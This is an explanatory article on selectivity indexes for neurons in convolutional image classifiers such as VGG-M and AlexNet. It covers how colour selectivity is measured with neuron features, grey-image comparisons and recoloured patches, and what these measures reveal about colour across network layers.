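# Selectivity indexes for neurons in convolutional vision networks

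## What is a selectivity index?

A selectivity index is a number that measures how strongly a neuron's response depends on one property of an image, such as its colour or the kind of object in it. Neuroscientists devised such indexes for cells in the visual parts of the brain. Machine learning researchers later adapted the idea for convolutional neural networks, which classify images by passing them through layers of simple pattern detectors. They wanted to learn what the individual detectors in a trained network respond to. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, proposed one index for colour and one for object class. Their main requirement was that an index let researchers rank a network's neurons by how strongly their activity is associated with the property. CVC-Color's *nefesi*, the software package for the same framework,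 comes with a stricter definition, in which a high index means that a slight change in the property considerably lowers the neuron's response.

### Neurons in a convolutional network

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer applies a set of filters to this grid. Each filter is a small block of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. In the first layer of VGG-M, the network that Rafegas and colleagues studied, each filter is 7 pixels high and 7 wide, so it has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. The network places the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. If the sum is negative, ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces it with zero. The result is the activation, which is high when the patch resembles the pattern in the weights.

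The network then moves the filter along by two pixels and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. This produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, that shows where the pattern appears in the image. VGG-M's first layer has 96 filters and so produces 96 feature maps. These maps are the input to the second layer, so its filters can detect combinations, such as an edge next to a patch of red. Between convolutions, networks of this type also apply max-pooling, which keeps only the highest activation in each small neighbourhood and can shrink the map (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015, *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*).

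Because every layer draws on patches of the layer before it, deeper layers draw on more of the image. The receptive field is the patch of the input image that can affect a neuron's activation at one position. In VGG-M it measures 7 pixels across in the first convolutional layer, then 27, 75, 107 and finally 139, so that a neuron in the fifth layer covers nearly 400 times the area of one in the first. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describe what comes with the growth in size: early neurons respond to edges, middle ones to complex textures, and those of the final layer to whole objects. (Neuroscientists sometimes use "receptive field" for the stimulus that excites a cell most. The pixel sizes above refer to the region only.)

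What counts as one neuron is a matter of convention. Strictly, each position in a feature map is a separate neuron with its own patch of the image. But all the positions in a map share the same weights, so they detect the same pattern in different places, and describing each one separately would be repetitive. CVC-Color therefore uses "filter" and "neuron" interchangeably to mean one filter together with all the positions at which the network applies it. Other researchers call this a unit, channel or feature map. In the brain, by contrast, two cells that respond to the same edge in different parts of the visual field are separate neurons, each with its own connections.

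Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Devil in the Details*, trained VGG-M on labelled photographs from ImageNet. The part of ImageNet that Rafegas and colleagues used holds 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and each image has one class label, such as "ladybug" or "digital clock". VGG-M has five convolutional layers with 96, 256, 512, 512 and 512 neurons, 1,888 in all, followed by two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each and a last layer with one score for each class. *Evaluating Two-Stream CNN for Video Classification* (2015) reports a top-5 error of 13.5% for VGG-M, meaning that for 13.5% of the validation images the right class was not among the five highest-scoring classes. That was a good result at the time, but later networks do far better. Rafegas and colleagues picked VGG-M because its structure resembles that of networks whose internal representations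 other researchers had found to compete with human performance. They report similar results for two sister networks, VGG-F and VGG-S.

### From brain cells to a ratio

Researchers observed selectivity before anyone expressed it as a number. In *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1968) recorded the electrical pulses, or spikes, of single cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, while showing lightly anaesthetised monkeys spots and lines of light. Most cells fired best for a line at one particular angle. They responded less as the experimenters turned the line away from that angle, and usually stopped responding well before it had turned 90 degrees. Far fewer cells were selective for colour. Of 177 rhesus cells of the most common type, they judged twelve, about 7%, to be clearly colour specific, including one that fired briskly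 for blue lines and not at all for white ones.

Judgements like these sort cells into kinds, but measuring selectivity requires a tuning curve. Albright (1984) describes how to obtain one in *Direction and Orientation Selectivity of Neurons in Visual Area MT of the Macaque*. He recorded from V1 and from MT, an area that receives direct connections from V1 and has many motion-sensitive cells. A computer swept a slit of light across each cell's receptive field in 16 directions, 22.5 degrees apart, five times each in shuffled order. The tuning curve is a plot of the cell's average firing rate against direction. It peaks at the cell's preferred direction and drops on either side.

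Sixteen points per cell are awkward to compare across a hundred cells, and an index reduces them to one. A common form is the contrast ratio

(a − b) / (a + b)

where *a* is the response to the preferred stimulus and *b* the response to a comparison, for instance the same bar moving the opposite way. A cell that fires 30 spikes for one and 10 for the other scores (30 − 10) / (30 + 10) = 0.5. Equal responses give 0, and silence for the comparison stimulus gives 1. A cell ten times as active, with 300 spikes and 100, also scores 0.5, so the ratio puts quiet and vigorous cells on the same scale. It also works for quite different properties. *Precise visuotopic organization of the blind spot representation in primate V1* uses it for eye preference, with one eye's response as *a* and the other's as *b*. There the sign carries information too, since a negative score means that the second eye drives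 the cell more.

Albright used a similar formula, 1 − b/a, which gives the cell with 30 and 10 spikes a score of 0.67 instead of 0.5. For slits of light, his V1 neurons averaged 0.55 and his MT neurons 1.00, and he concluded that MT neurons are more selective for one direction of motion along their preferred axis. This comparison is valid because he applied one formula to both areas under the same conditions. Comparing scores across papers can easily mislead, because the same cell would score 0.55 on Albright's formula and 0.38 on the contrast ratio. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, warn readers to check which version a paper uses. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway*, which tests a model network against recordings from the brain, avoids the problem by computing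 three direction indexes for the same model units, each based on a measure from earlier neuron studies.

By the early 1980s, researchers wanted statistics on whole populations of cells. De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell (1982) set out to provide them for spatial frequency, the fineness of striped patterns, in *Spatial Frequency Selectivity of Cells in Macaque Visual Cortex*. De Valois, Yund and Hepler (1982) studied angle and motion in *The orientation and direction selectivity of cells in macaque visual cortex*. A graded number also suits the biology better than a list of cell types, because the degree of selectivity in the upper layers of monkey V1 varies continuously from cell to cell, according to *Concomitant sensitivity to orientation, direction, and color of cells* (1995). *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) applied the contrast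 ratio to object classes in artificial networks and cited the 1982 neuroscience as one inspiration.

### Three choices behind every index

Anyone who defines an index has to decide which images to show, which responses to count, and how to reduce those responses to one number. Four examples show how much these choices can vary.

| Index | Images | Responses | Reduction to one number |
|---|---|---|---|
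| Motion direction, Albright | Slits, spots or dot patterns moving in 16 directions | Average firing rate around the peak of the response | 1 − b/a, preferred against opposite direction |
| Object class, Morcos and colleagues | All images of a labelled test set | Average over all positions of the feature map, then over each class | (a − b)/(a + b), best class against the mean of all others |
| Object class, Rafegas and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | Only the patches with the highest activations, at most 100 per neuron | A count of the classes among those patches |
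| Colour, Rafegas and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | The same patches, averaged into one picture | An angle that measures how far the picture's colours depart from grey |

With a moving bar, an experimenter can vary one property and hold the rest constant, which a set of photographs doesn't allow. Rafegas and colleagues found a neuron in the fourth layer of VGG-M that responds to red mushrooms, and in a set of photographs the red and the mushroom shape appear together. An index calculated from such images shows what the patches that excite the neuron have in common. It can't show whether the activation would drop if the mushroom were brown, which the definition in CVC-Color's software calls for, because that can only be tested by changing the image. Class labels add another complication because they apply to whole photographs, so a 7-pixel patch from a ladybug picture counts as "ladybug"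 even if it shows only leaf.

For neurons in the brain, choosing which responses to count is largely a matter of timing. *Enhancement and contextual modulation of visuospatial processing by thalamocollicular projections*, for example, counts spikes from 100 to 1,000 milliseconds after the stimulus appears and subtracts the cell's spontaneous activity. A standard image classifier has no spontaneous activity and gives the same activation every time for the same image, but each neuron has activations at many positions, and the way these are summarized can reverse its measured preference. Suppose a feature map has 100 positions. The neuron's activation is 50 at one position and 0 everywhere else for a photograph of a ladybug, and 2 at every position for a photograph of a lawn. The neuron prefers the ladybug by 50 to 2 (a contrast ratio of 0.92) if we take the highest activation, but prefers the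 lawn by 2 to 0.5 (a ratio of 0.6) if we average over the map. Rafegas and colleagues use the patches that excite a neuron most, while Morcos and colleagues average over the map, so their class indexes can disagree about a neuron even if the same formula is applied.

Reducing a neuron's responses to one number can cause problems that neuroscientists know well. For example, the contrast ratio stays between 0 and 1 only if no response is negative. *Organization of Neural Population Code in Mouse Visual System* uses data from 26,186 mouse cells, with activity measured as a change in fluorescence, which can fall below zero. The analysis had to discard 663 orientation scores below 0 and another 1,871 above 2. Networks with ReLU avoid this problem because ReLU removes negative activations.

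Noise can make an unselective cell look selective. Mazurek and colleagues simulated a cell with no orientation preference, added random noise, and averaged ten trials per direction. Its index should have been 0 but came out at 0.58. The formula takes the largest response as the preferred one, so chance differences always raise the index. For angles, this bias can be reduced by treating each response as an arrow pointing in the direction of its stimulus, adding the arrows, and dividing the length of the sum by the total response. (For orientation, the angle is doubled first, since a line turned by 180 degrees is the same line.) Chance responses in many directions then tend to cancel. Object classes do not lie on a circle, so this method cannot be used for them. A network has no trial noise, but an index that picks out the best of 1,000 classes from a limited number of images per class is open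 to the same bias.

### Localist and distributed codes

Selectivity indexes were appealing partly because they bore on the old question of whether the brain uses a localist or a distributed code. In a localist code, a single neuron stands for one object or class, so the ladybug neuron alone shows whether a ladybug is in view. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity across many neurons stands for an object, and each neuron contributes to the patterns for many objects. Eight on-off neurons can represent eight objects in a localist code and up to 256 in a distributed one.

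Neuroscientists have found both selective neurons and neurons with ambiguous tuning. Barrett and colleagues cite "concept cells", which respond to one individual object largely regardless of how it looks. They also cite studies in which clearly tuned neurons were relatively uncommon and neurons with ambiguous tuning often carried much of the information needed for a task, especially when researchers analysed them as a population. How common each kind appears depends on which neurons researchers record. Mazurek and colleagues note that electrophysiologists used to search for cells by showing an oriented stimulus as they moved the electrode, so they tended to find selective ones. A trained network such as VGG-M avoids this bias because researchers can measure all 1,888 of its convolutional neurons on any image.

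Rafegas and colleagues speculate that neurons with a high score on their class index fit a localist code and that neurons with a low score are part of a distributed one, with many degrees in between. But the index describes one neuron, whereas a code is the way a whole layer represents an object. A neuron gets the highest possible score if its 100 top-scoring patches all come from ladybug photographs. ImageNet has about 1,200 images per class on average, so those patches may come from only a twelfth of the ladybug photographs, and the neuron may not respond to the rest. It would then be a poor ladybug detector, and the network would need other neurons to recognise most ladybugs. A low score is also hard to interpret, because, as Morcos and colleagues point out, a neuron with a little information about every class gets a low score on their index, even though a later layer could combine it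 with others to tell the classes apart.

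## How is a neuron's selectivity to colour calculated?

There are two main ways to calculate how selective a neuron is to colour. One is to collect the image patches that excite the neuron most and measure how much colour they have in common. The other is to change the colours in an image, for example by turning it grey, and measure how much the activation changes.

### The neuron feature

Rafegas and colleagues first select a set of patches for the neuron. For each photograph in ImageNet, they record the neuron's highest activation at any position, so each photograph supplies at most one patch. They divide this activation by the neuron's highest activation for any photograph to get the relative activation, which is 1 for the top patch and lower for the rest. They keep up to 100 patches with a relative activation of at least 0.7. For example, if the neuron's highest activation is 50, a patch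 needs an activation of at least 35 to qualify.

Nearly every photograph contains edges, so many photographs excite a neuron in an early layer almost as much as the top one does. For these neurons, the cap of 100 patches keeps the set manageable. Neurons in deeper layers tend to respond strongly to only a few images, and the 70% rule excludes patches that excite them only weakly. One hundred patches come from under 0.01% of ImageNet's photographs, so anything calculated from them describes only the neuron's strongest responses.

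The neuron feature is the average of these patches, with each patch multiplied by its relative activation:

neuron feature = (w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ) / n

Here I₁ is the first patch, w₁ is its relative activation, and n is the number of patches. The formula applies to each pixel separately. Suppose there are three patches with relative activations of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and their top-left pixels have red values of 200, 180 and 220. The top-left pixel of the neuron feature then has a red value of (200 + 162 + 176) / 3 = 179. A true weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.7, and give 199. The published formula makes the neuron feature a little too dark. This doesn't affect the colour index, because every pixel is darkened by the same factor.

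The weights of a first-layer filter form a small colour picture, but filters in later layers act on feature maps, so their weights have no colours to look at. In *Color spaces emerging from deep convolutional networks*, Rafegas and Vanrell (2016) therefore inverted the filters, running the network's operations backwards from a filter to an image, and proposed a colour selectivity index on that basis. Some operations, such as max-pooling, discard information and have no exact inverse, so the image becomes less intelligible as more of these operations lie below the neuron. The neuron feature, which came later, averages real patches instead, so it needs no inversion and keeps the look of natural images.

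A neuron feature, the average of a neuron's top-scoring patches, is sharp where the patches agree and blurred where they differ. To test how well these features represent their neurons, Rafegas and colleagues fed each one back into the network as an input. Neurons generally responded strongly to their own feature, but the match was poorer in the second layer and worsened from the third layer to the fifth. The researchers attribute the mismatch in the second layer to texture neurons and to dead neurons, which no image activates, and the later decline to growing invariance. For example, if a neuron responds to a dog's face anywhere in its receptive field, its top-scoring patches don't line up. Their average may be a brown blur that barely activates the neuron.

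### From a picture to an angle

The next steps measure how far the colours of the neuron feature depart from grey. Rafegas and colleagues place its pixels in an opponent colour space, which has one axis for intensity and two for colour. A common version converts red, green and blue values (R, G, B) as follows:

- intensity = (R + G + B) / √3
- red against green = (R − G) / √2
- yellow against blue = (R + G − 2B) / √6

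A grey pixel has equal amounts of red, green and blue, so both of its colour coordinates are 0 and it lies on the intensity axis. A strong red with values of 200, 20 and 20 has an intensity of 139 and colour coordinates of 127 and 73, so it lies far from the axis.

Each pixel also gets a weight equal to the inverse of its standard deviation across the patches. A pixel that has nearly the same colour in every patch counts for more than one that varies, so a small coloured area can affect the result if its colour is consistent across the patches. In the fifth layer of VGG-M, a patch has 139 × 139 = 19,321 pixels, and a red area of 20 × 20 pixels covers 2% of it. If the standard deviation is 10 inside the red area and 50 everywhere else, the weights are 0.1 and 0.02, and the red area's share of the total weight rises to almost 10%.

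Weighted principal component analysis then finds the direction in which the colours vary most. If we plot every pixel as a point in the opponent space, the points form a cloud, and the first principal component is the cloud's longest axis. For a black-and-white pattern, the cloud stretches along the intensity axis. For stripes of red and equally bright green, it lies at right angles to that axis. The index is the angle between the first principal component (v) and the intensity axis (b), divided by 90 degrees:

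index = arccos( b·v / (‖b‖ ‖v‖) ) / 90

The fraction inside the brackets is the cosine of the angle. A cosine of 0.8 gives 36.9 degrees and an index of 36.9 / 90 = 0.41. A cosine of 0.2 gives 78.5 degrees and an index of 0.87. A pattern of pure yellow on black scores 0.39, and an edge between orange and pure blue scores 0.88. An index of 0.5 means the colours vary as much in hue or saturation as in intensity.

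Rafegas and colleagues suggest applying an existing colour-naming method to the neuron feature, which would give the neuron a separate index for each basic colour, such as red or green.

### Cases in which the angle misleads

The published formula can give an index above 1, the intended maximum, because software may return a principal component pointing either way along its axis. If the direction is reversed, a cosine of 0.8 becomes −0.8, the angle becomes 143.1 degrees, and the index comes out at 1.59. Taking the absolute value of the cosine fixes this.

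The index is more problematic for a neuron feature with one uniform hue. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average colour. If every pixel is the same red, the subtraction reduces the cloud to a single point and the index is undefined. Real neuron features always vary a little, and this small variation determines the score. If the picture shows a red surface that fades into shadow, its red, green and blue values shrink in proportion, for example from 200, 20 and 20 to 100, 10 and 10, and the index is 0.52. If the surface is just as red but lies under a patchy haze that adds equal amounts of red, green and blue, the cloud runs parallel to the intensity axis and the index is 0.

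Without the subtraction, the uniform red would score 0.52, but no neuron feature could score above 0.61, because pixel values are never negative. Pure red, green and blue would each score 0.61, and pure yellow only 0.39. With the subtraction, the index measures colour contrast within the picture, so a very colourful picture can still get a low score.

Another difficult case is a neuron that responds to either of two colours. Suppose that 50 of its top-scoring patches are orange (255, 128, 0), the other 50 are blue (0, 127, 255), and all have the same relative activation. The average is an even grey, so the neuron gets the same score as one that ignores colour. Rafegas and colleagues note that patches of different colours tend to average to a greyish picture with a low index, which is consistent with their aim of measuring selectivity to one specific colour. But a low score doesn't show that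 colour is irrelevant to the neuron.

The index can also be too high. A neuron might respond to black spots on a lighter shell, whatever the shell's colour. If most ladybugs in ImageNet are red, the neuron feature shows black on red and the index is about 0.5, even if a grey ladybug would excite the neuron just as much. In *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues (2023) attribute this error to the method's assumption that the filter has the same colour properties as the average patch.

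### Comparing colour with grey

The simplest way to change an image's colours is to remove them. Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk (2017), in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for two networks, VGG-19 and AlexNet, with 3,000 photographs from one collection and 15,000 from ImageNet. For each photograph, they averaged a neuron's activation over its feature map, once for the original and once for a grey copy. Their colour sensitivity is the difference between the two means:

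sensitivity = mean activation for colour images − mean activation for grey images

Most neurons scored close to 0. A negative score means that the neuron is more active when the colour is gone, so Engilberge and colleagues use the absolute value to decide which neurons are sensitive. They count a neuron as colour-sensitive if this value is more than twice the standard deviation of the scores in its layer.

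That cut-off varies by layer. If the scores in a layer follow a bell curve around 0, about 5% of its neurons pass, however much removing the colour changes activations. Engilberge and colleagues report that about 7% of neurons were colour-sensitive in every layer, with small variations, but much of that stability may come from the cut-off. Their method can pick out the most colour-sensitive neurons in a layer, but we can't tell from the number of these neurons which layer uses colour most.

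A raw difference also depends on how active a neuron is. Suppose one neuron's mean activation falls from 5.0 to 4.5 when colour is removed, and another's falls from 0.5 to 0. Both have a sensitivity of 0.5, although the first lost a tenth of its activation and the second lost all of it. Averaging over every photograph makes this worse, because a neuron that responds only to rare objects has a low mean. If 100 photographs out of 15,000 give a mean activation of 3 and the rest give 0, the overall mean is 0.02, so removing colour can lower it by at most 0.02.

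Rafegas and Vanrell avoided both problems by returning to the top-scoring patches. Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, measured the colour tuning of neurons with ImageNet images and synthetic versions of them. Their 2018 article, *Color encoding in biologically-inspired convolutional neural networks*, is the source of the index that later researchers use most. *Planckian Jitter* (2022), a paper on training networks to handle realistic changes in lighting, and Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues both give its formula as

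index = 1 − (w′₁ + w′₂ + … + w′ₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where w₁ is the relative activation for the first top-scoring patch and w′₁ is the value for a grey copy of the same patch. If the relative activations of 100 patches add up to 80 in colour and 20 in grey, the index is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. If the grey copies add up to 76, it is 0.05. Both sums are divided by the neuron's highest activation, which cancels out, so the index is simply the share of the activation that disappears with the colour. Applied to all their photographs, it would give 0.1 and 1 for the two neurons with equal differences in the previous paragraph.

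This index has a different scale from the angle index. *Planckian Jitter* counts a neuron as highly colour selective above 0.25 and as practically colour-blind below 0.1, using cut-offs based on the 2018 analysis. A neuron can keep almost three quarters of its activation when its images are turned grey and still count as highly selective. An angle index of 0.25 means that the neuron feature's colours vary mostly from dark to light.

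The grey comparison gives the right result for both neurons where the angle gives the wrong one. The orange-or-blue neuron loses its activation when either kind of patch turns grey, and the spotted-shell neuron keeps it. For less contrived neurons, the two approaches can agree. Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues show five neurons from a network's last convolutional layer, with scores from low to high. The patches that most strongly activate the low-scoring neurons have many hues, and those for the high-scoring neurons have a narrow range, but five examples can't establish how often this holds.

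*Planckian Jitter* offers a better test, because its experiments varied how useful colour was during training. The networks were trained on unlabelled photographs to produce similar outputs for differently altered copies of the same picture. In the standard procedure, the alterations include random colour shifts and random conversion to grey, which should make a network less sensitive to colour. Networks trained this way had far fewer colour-sensitive neurons in their last layer, and leaving out the conversion to grey raised the number considerably. The index therefore responds to what it is meant to measure, but the test is lenient because the index is itself based on conversion to grey.

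### What a drop in activation can hide

A neuron's activation can fall when patches are turned grey even if the neuron is not selective for colour. These patches excite the neuron most out of more than a million photographs, so almost any change to them is likely to reduce the activation, and even a slight blur might do so. A cut-off of 0.1 for colour-blind neurons allows for some of this, but a stronger test would compare the drop with the one caused by another change of similar size.

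The result also depends on how colours are converted to grey. Averaging the three values turns pure blue (0, 0, 255) into a grey of 85. Many image programs instead weight red, green and blue by about 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11 to match perceived brightness, which gives 29. A neuron that responds to bright areas of any colour, but whose top-scoring patches happen to be blue, would lose more activation under the weighted formula and look more colour selective than it is.

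A deep neuron may also lose activation because its inputs have changed, since a network trained mostly on colour photographs may process a grey one poorly from its earliest layers. Flachot (2022), in *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks*, lists oversensitivity to the loss of colour as one way such networks differ from human vision. The index would correctly show that the neuron depends on colour, but not whether it combines its inputs in a colour-specific way.

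The grey comparison also doesn't show which hue a neuron prefers. A neuron that responds only to red and one that responds to any vivid colour can both score 0.75, and telling them apart requires images in which the colour varies.

### Single-hue images

Engilberge and colleagues made 100 images, each filled with one fully saturated colour, with hues spaced evenly around the colour circle. They fed these to the network and plotted activation against hue for each neuron that had passed their colour-against-grey test. The plots resemble the tuning curves that neuroscientists draw for the direction of a moving bar.

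The number of peaks in the curve indicates how simple the neuron's colour preference is. Most of the colour-sensitive neurons had one or two peaks. One neuron in a late layer peaked at both red and green. Another was active for almost every hue, but its activity dropped at one colour. Red lies at both ends of the hue scale, so a program that doesn't join the ends could miscount a red peak.

Some neurons that had passed the grey test did not respond to any plain colour. Engilberge and colleagues presume that these neurons need shapes or textures. A first-layer filter that detects edges with red on the left and green on the right would behave this way. Its weights for red are positive on the left and negative on the right, and its weights for green are the reverse. On a picture of one uniform colour, the two halves cancel and the sum is 0 for every hue, so a test with plain colours would miss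 this filter even though it depends entirely on colour.

Fully saturated hues also differ in brightness. Pure yellow combines full red and full green, so its values add up to 510, while those of pure red add up to 255. A neuron that only adds up the three values would have peaks at yellow, cyan and magenta, and its curve would look like a complicated colour preference. The grey test should remove most such neurons beforehand, if the conversion to grey preserves the sum.

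Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, added words to the coloured pictures. They studied CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with captions, and applied the 2018 index to the part of it that processes images. To find out what colour meant to each neuron, they also made 495,000 pictures of colour words, such as "green" written in red on a blue background. The word, the lettering and the background always had different colours. Their colour-label index is the share of a neuron's total relative activation, over its top-scoring pictures, that comes from pictures with a given label:

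index for red lettering = sum of relative activations for pictures with red lettering / sum for all top-scoring pictures

If the scores of the top-scoring pictures add up to 90, and those with red lettering contribute 72, the index for red lettering is 0.8. Pictures chosen at random would give about 0.09, because there are eleven colours. Since the word and the colours vary separately, the index distinguishes neurons that respond to the colour red from those that respond to the written word "red" and those that respond to red in every form. Arias and colleagues excluded neurons whose highest activation for these pictures was less than half of their highest for ImageNet, since a ranking of weak responses would be poor evidence of what a neuron normally detects.

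### Recoloured patches

Many deeper neurons need natural shapes to respond, and flat colours and lettering leave these out. In *Color for object recognition*, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021) kept the shapes and changed the colours inside them. Working with AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, they started from the patches that excite each neuron most, as Rafegas and colleagues do. They then divided each patch into segments with k-means clustering, which groups pixels with similar colours. A picture of a ladybug on a leaf might split into a red segment for the shell and a green one for the leaf.

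Next, they varied the hue and chroma of each segment separately, where chroma is the distance of a colour from grey. Changing the shell from red through orange and yellow to blue, while the leaf stays green, gives a tuning curve for the shell, and changing only the leaf gives one for the leaf. If the activation falls only when the shell changes, the neuron depends on the shell's colour, but if it also falls when the leaf changes, the neuron may depend on the contrast between red and green. Reducing the chroma step by step shows whether the neuron responds only to a vivid red or equally to a pale one, which a single comparison with grey can't show.

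This procedure comes closest to the definition in CVC-Color's software, which concerns slight changes in a property. Removing all colour is a drastic change, and it could reduce the activation of a neuron that responds to everything from orange to purple as much as that of a neuron that responds only to a narrow band of reds. Small steps in hue distinguish the two, because the narrow neuron's activation falls quickly while the broad one's stays high.

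Four hypothetical neurons show how the methods differ. The entries are what the formulas imply.

| The neuron responds to | Angle of the neuron feature | Colour against grey | Single-hue images | Recoloured segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain red areas | 0 to about 0.6, depending on shading | High | One peak, at red | One peak, at red |
| Orange areas or blue areas | Near 0 | High | Two peaks | Two peaks |
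| Black spots on a shell of any colour, when most photographs show red shells | About 0.5 | Near 0 | No response | Flat curve for the shell's hue |
| Edges between red and equally bright green | Near 1 | High | No response | Activation falls when either side changes |

Recolouring segments gives the most informative result in every row, but it also takes the most work and involves the most choices. The experimenter has to decide how many segments to make, and a segment that joins a red shell to a red flower behind it would mix their effects. The curves describe the neuron only around the chosen patches. If all the patches chosen for the orange-or-blue neuron are orange sunsets, turning the sky blue may not produce a second peak, because the neuron might respond to blue only in the shape of a bird. The neuron feature would not show the bird either, but birds would appear among the top-scoring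 patches if the experimenter collected enough patches.

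## What do colour indexes show about the layers of a network?

Networks trained to recognise objects have colour-selective neurons in every convolutional layer. Researchers disagree about whether colour matters less in the deeper layers, largely because they used different images and measures.

Rafegas and colleagues applied their angle index, which measures how far the colours of a neuron feature depart from grey, to VGG-M. They found that 40% of neurons are colour selective in the first layer, 30% in the second and around 20% in the deeper ones. They conclude that the shallow layers are mainly responsible for representing colour, although a substantial part of the deeper layers is devoted to it. Class selectivity, by contrast, increases with depth.

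These percentages are shares of layers that differ in size. The first layer has only 96 neurons, so 40% of it is about 38. The second layer has about 77 colour-selective neurons. Each of the last three layers has 512 neurons, of which about 100 are colour-selective. By this count, almost three quarters of VGG-M's colour-selective neurons are in its last three layers.

Averaging may also partly explain the fall from 40% to 20%, since neuron features become more blurred with depth and the blur can hide a small area of colour. Flachot makes this objection and also argues that colour biases in the photographs can affect the index.

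### What grey images show

Rafegas and colleagues also ran VGG-M on a subset of ImageNet photographs, in colour and in grey. The top-1 error, the share of photographs for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, rose from 27.50% in colour to 51.12% in grey, so the network lost about a third of its top-1 accuracy. The top-5 error rose from 10.14% to 26.37%.

Both sets show the same objects in the same positions, so the rise in error must come from the missing colour. But the test doesn't show which neurons carry the colour information, because it changes the input to the whole network. If a deep neuron's activation falls, the cause may be in an earlier layer. The error could also rise by the same amount whether a few neurons carried all the colour information or hundreds shared it.

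To find out which neurons matter, we have to switch neurons off while keeping the images in colour. Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues did this with VGG16, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, each trained separately on four small datasets. They sorted the filters of the last block into four ranges by the colour-against-grey index of 2018 and removed one range at a time. Removing filters with higher scores tended to reduce accuracy more. The trend is loose, though, because the biggest loss came from removing VGG16 filters with scores between 0.25 and 0.5. In VGG16 and DenseNet121, the effects ranged from a very slight gain to a loss of 21 percentage points, while ResNet50 never lost more than 2.

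The grey test also shows what one trained network depends on, which may be more than the task requires. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with and without random colour changes to the training images. Shifting the hues of the test images lowered accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points for the network trained without colour changes, but by only 2 points for the network trained with them. On unaltered images, the network trained with colour changes was just 0.3 points less accurate. It had learned not to rely on particular hues, but it could still use colour contrast, since a hue shift might turn a red bird on green leaves into a blue bird on red leaves.

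Wrong colours can impair recognition more than the absence of colour. In the AlexNet and VGG networks that Flachot studied, accuracy was lowest when the hue was about 90 degrees from the original, and lower than for grey versions of the same images. People also take longer to recognise a scene in the wrong colours than in grey. Flachot and Gegenfurtner also found that images which activate colour-sensitive neurons were more likely to be misclassified when their colours changed. This links the errors to those neurons more closely than the grey test does, but it's still a correlation. A picture of a lemon, for example, may excite yellow-selective neurons and also be hard to recognise without its colour for other reasons.

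### Three levels of colour representation

The share of neurons that are selective for colour doesn't show how they represent it. Rafegas and Vanrell classified a network's neurons by their colour tuning and proposed three levels of representation. In the early layers, neurons that respond to colour edges are organised around a few pairs of opposing colours, which Rafegas and Vanrell compare with V1. Neurons that respond to regions of a single colour cover the hue circle, and they sample it more finely beyond the first layer, as in V2, the next visual area. In the deeper layers, neurons respond to colour and shape together. Some respond to parts of objects such as a car wheel, and others to whole shapes such as a face or to an object surrounded by blue sky. Rafegas and Vanrell compare these neurons with V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, later areas in the brain's object-recognition pathway.

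Measurements of whole layers support the idea that colour and shape become bound together. *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks* compares the distances between a network's responses to different colours of the same object. If colour and shape were independent, the distance between red and orange would be the same for a car as for a cup. In both AlexNet and VGG-19, the pattern of distances differed more between objects as depth increased. Weaker colour information in deeper layers is unlikely to explain this, because untrained networks represent colour more weakly than trained ones, yet their distances are more alike across objects.

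The best evidence on the early layers comes from the first study in Flachot's thesis, *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018). It covers 35 copies of AlexNet, which differ because of random steps in training. First-layer neurons fall into two groups of about equal size, one responding mostly to colour and the other mostly to brightness. When Flachot pooled all 35 copies, the preferred hues of the colour neurons clustered along two axes at right angles. Colour cells in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to V1, also prefer two axes.

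AlexNet's early layers are divided into two streams because its developers ran them on separate processors. In 32 of the 35 copies, colour neurons and brightness neurons were separated between the streams more than chance would predict. The human visual system also separates colour from brightness early. Copies with stronger separation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.41), but accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point across the copies, so any benefit is small.

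At later stages, the networks' hue preferences no longer resemble the brain's. In macaques, cells in the thalamus are restricted to two colour axes, cells in V1 prefer a wider range of hues, and cells in V2 have no preferred axis. Flachot and Gegenfurtner found nearly the reverse in AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, where early neurons preferred a broad range of hues and late neurons mainly preferred hues along an axis from blue to orange. This result is compatible with the finer sampling that Rafegas and Vanrell saw just beyond the first layer, but it weakens the case for a layer-by-layer match with the brain.

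The training photographs probably account for part of the blue-orange preference. Rafegas and colleagues note that colour-selective neurons favour the colours that are common in ImageNet. Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues measured this relationship in the last block of their networks. Their datasets of natural scenes contain many orange pixels, from animals and other organic objects, and somewhat fewer blue ones, mainly from sky and water. In three of the four datasets, the number of filters preferring a hue correlated with the number of pixels of that hue, at 0.61 to 0.88. For a dataset of flowers, the correlation was only 0.17 to 0.28. Yellow-green is the most common range in that dataset, but it appears mostly in the background, and more filters preferred the orange-yellow of the flowers. Filters seem to favour a hue only if it helps with classification as well as being common.

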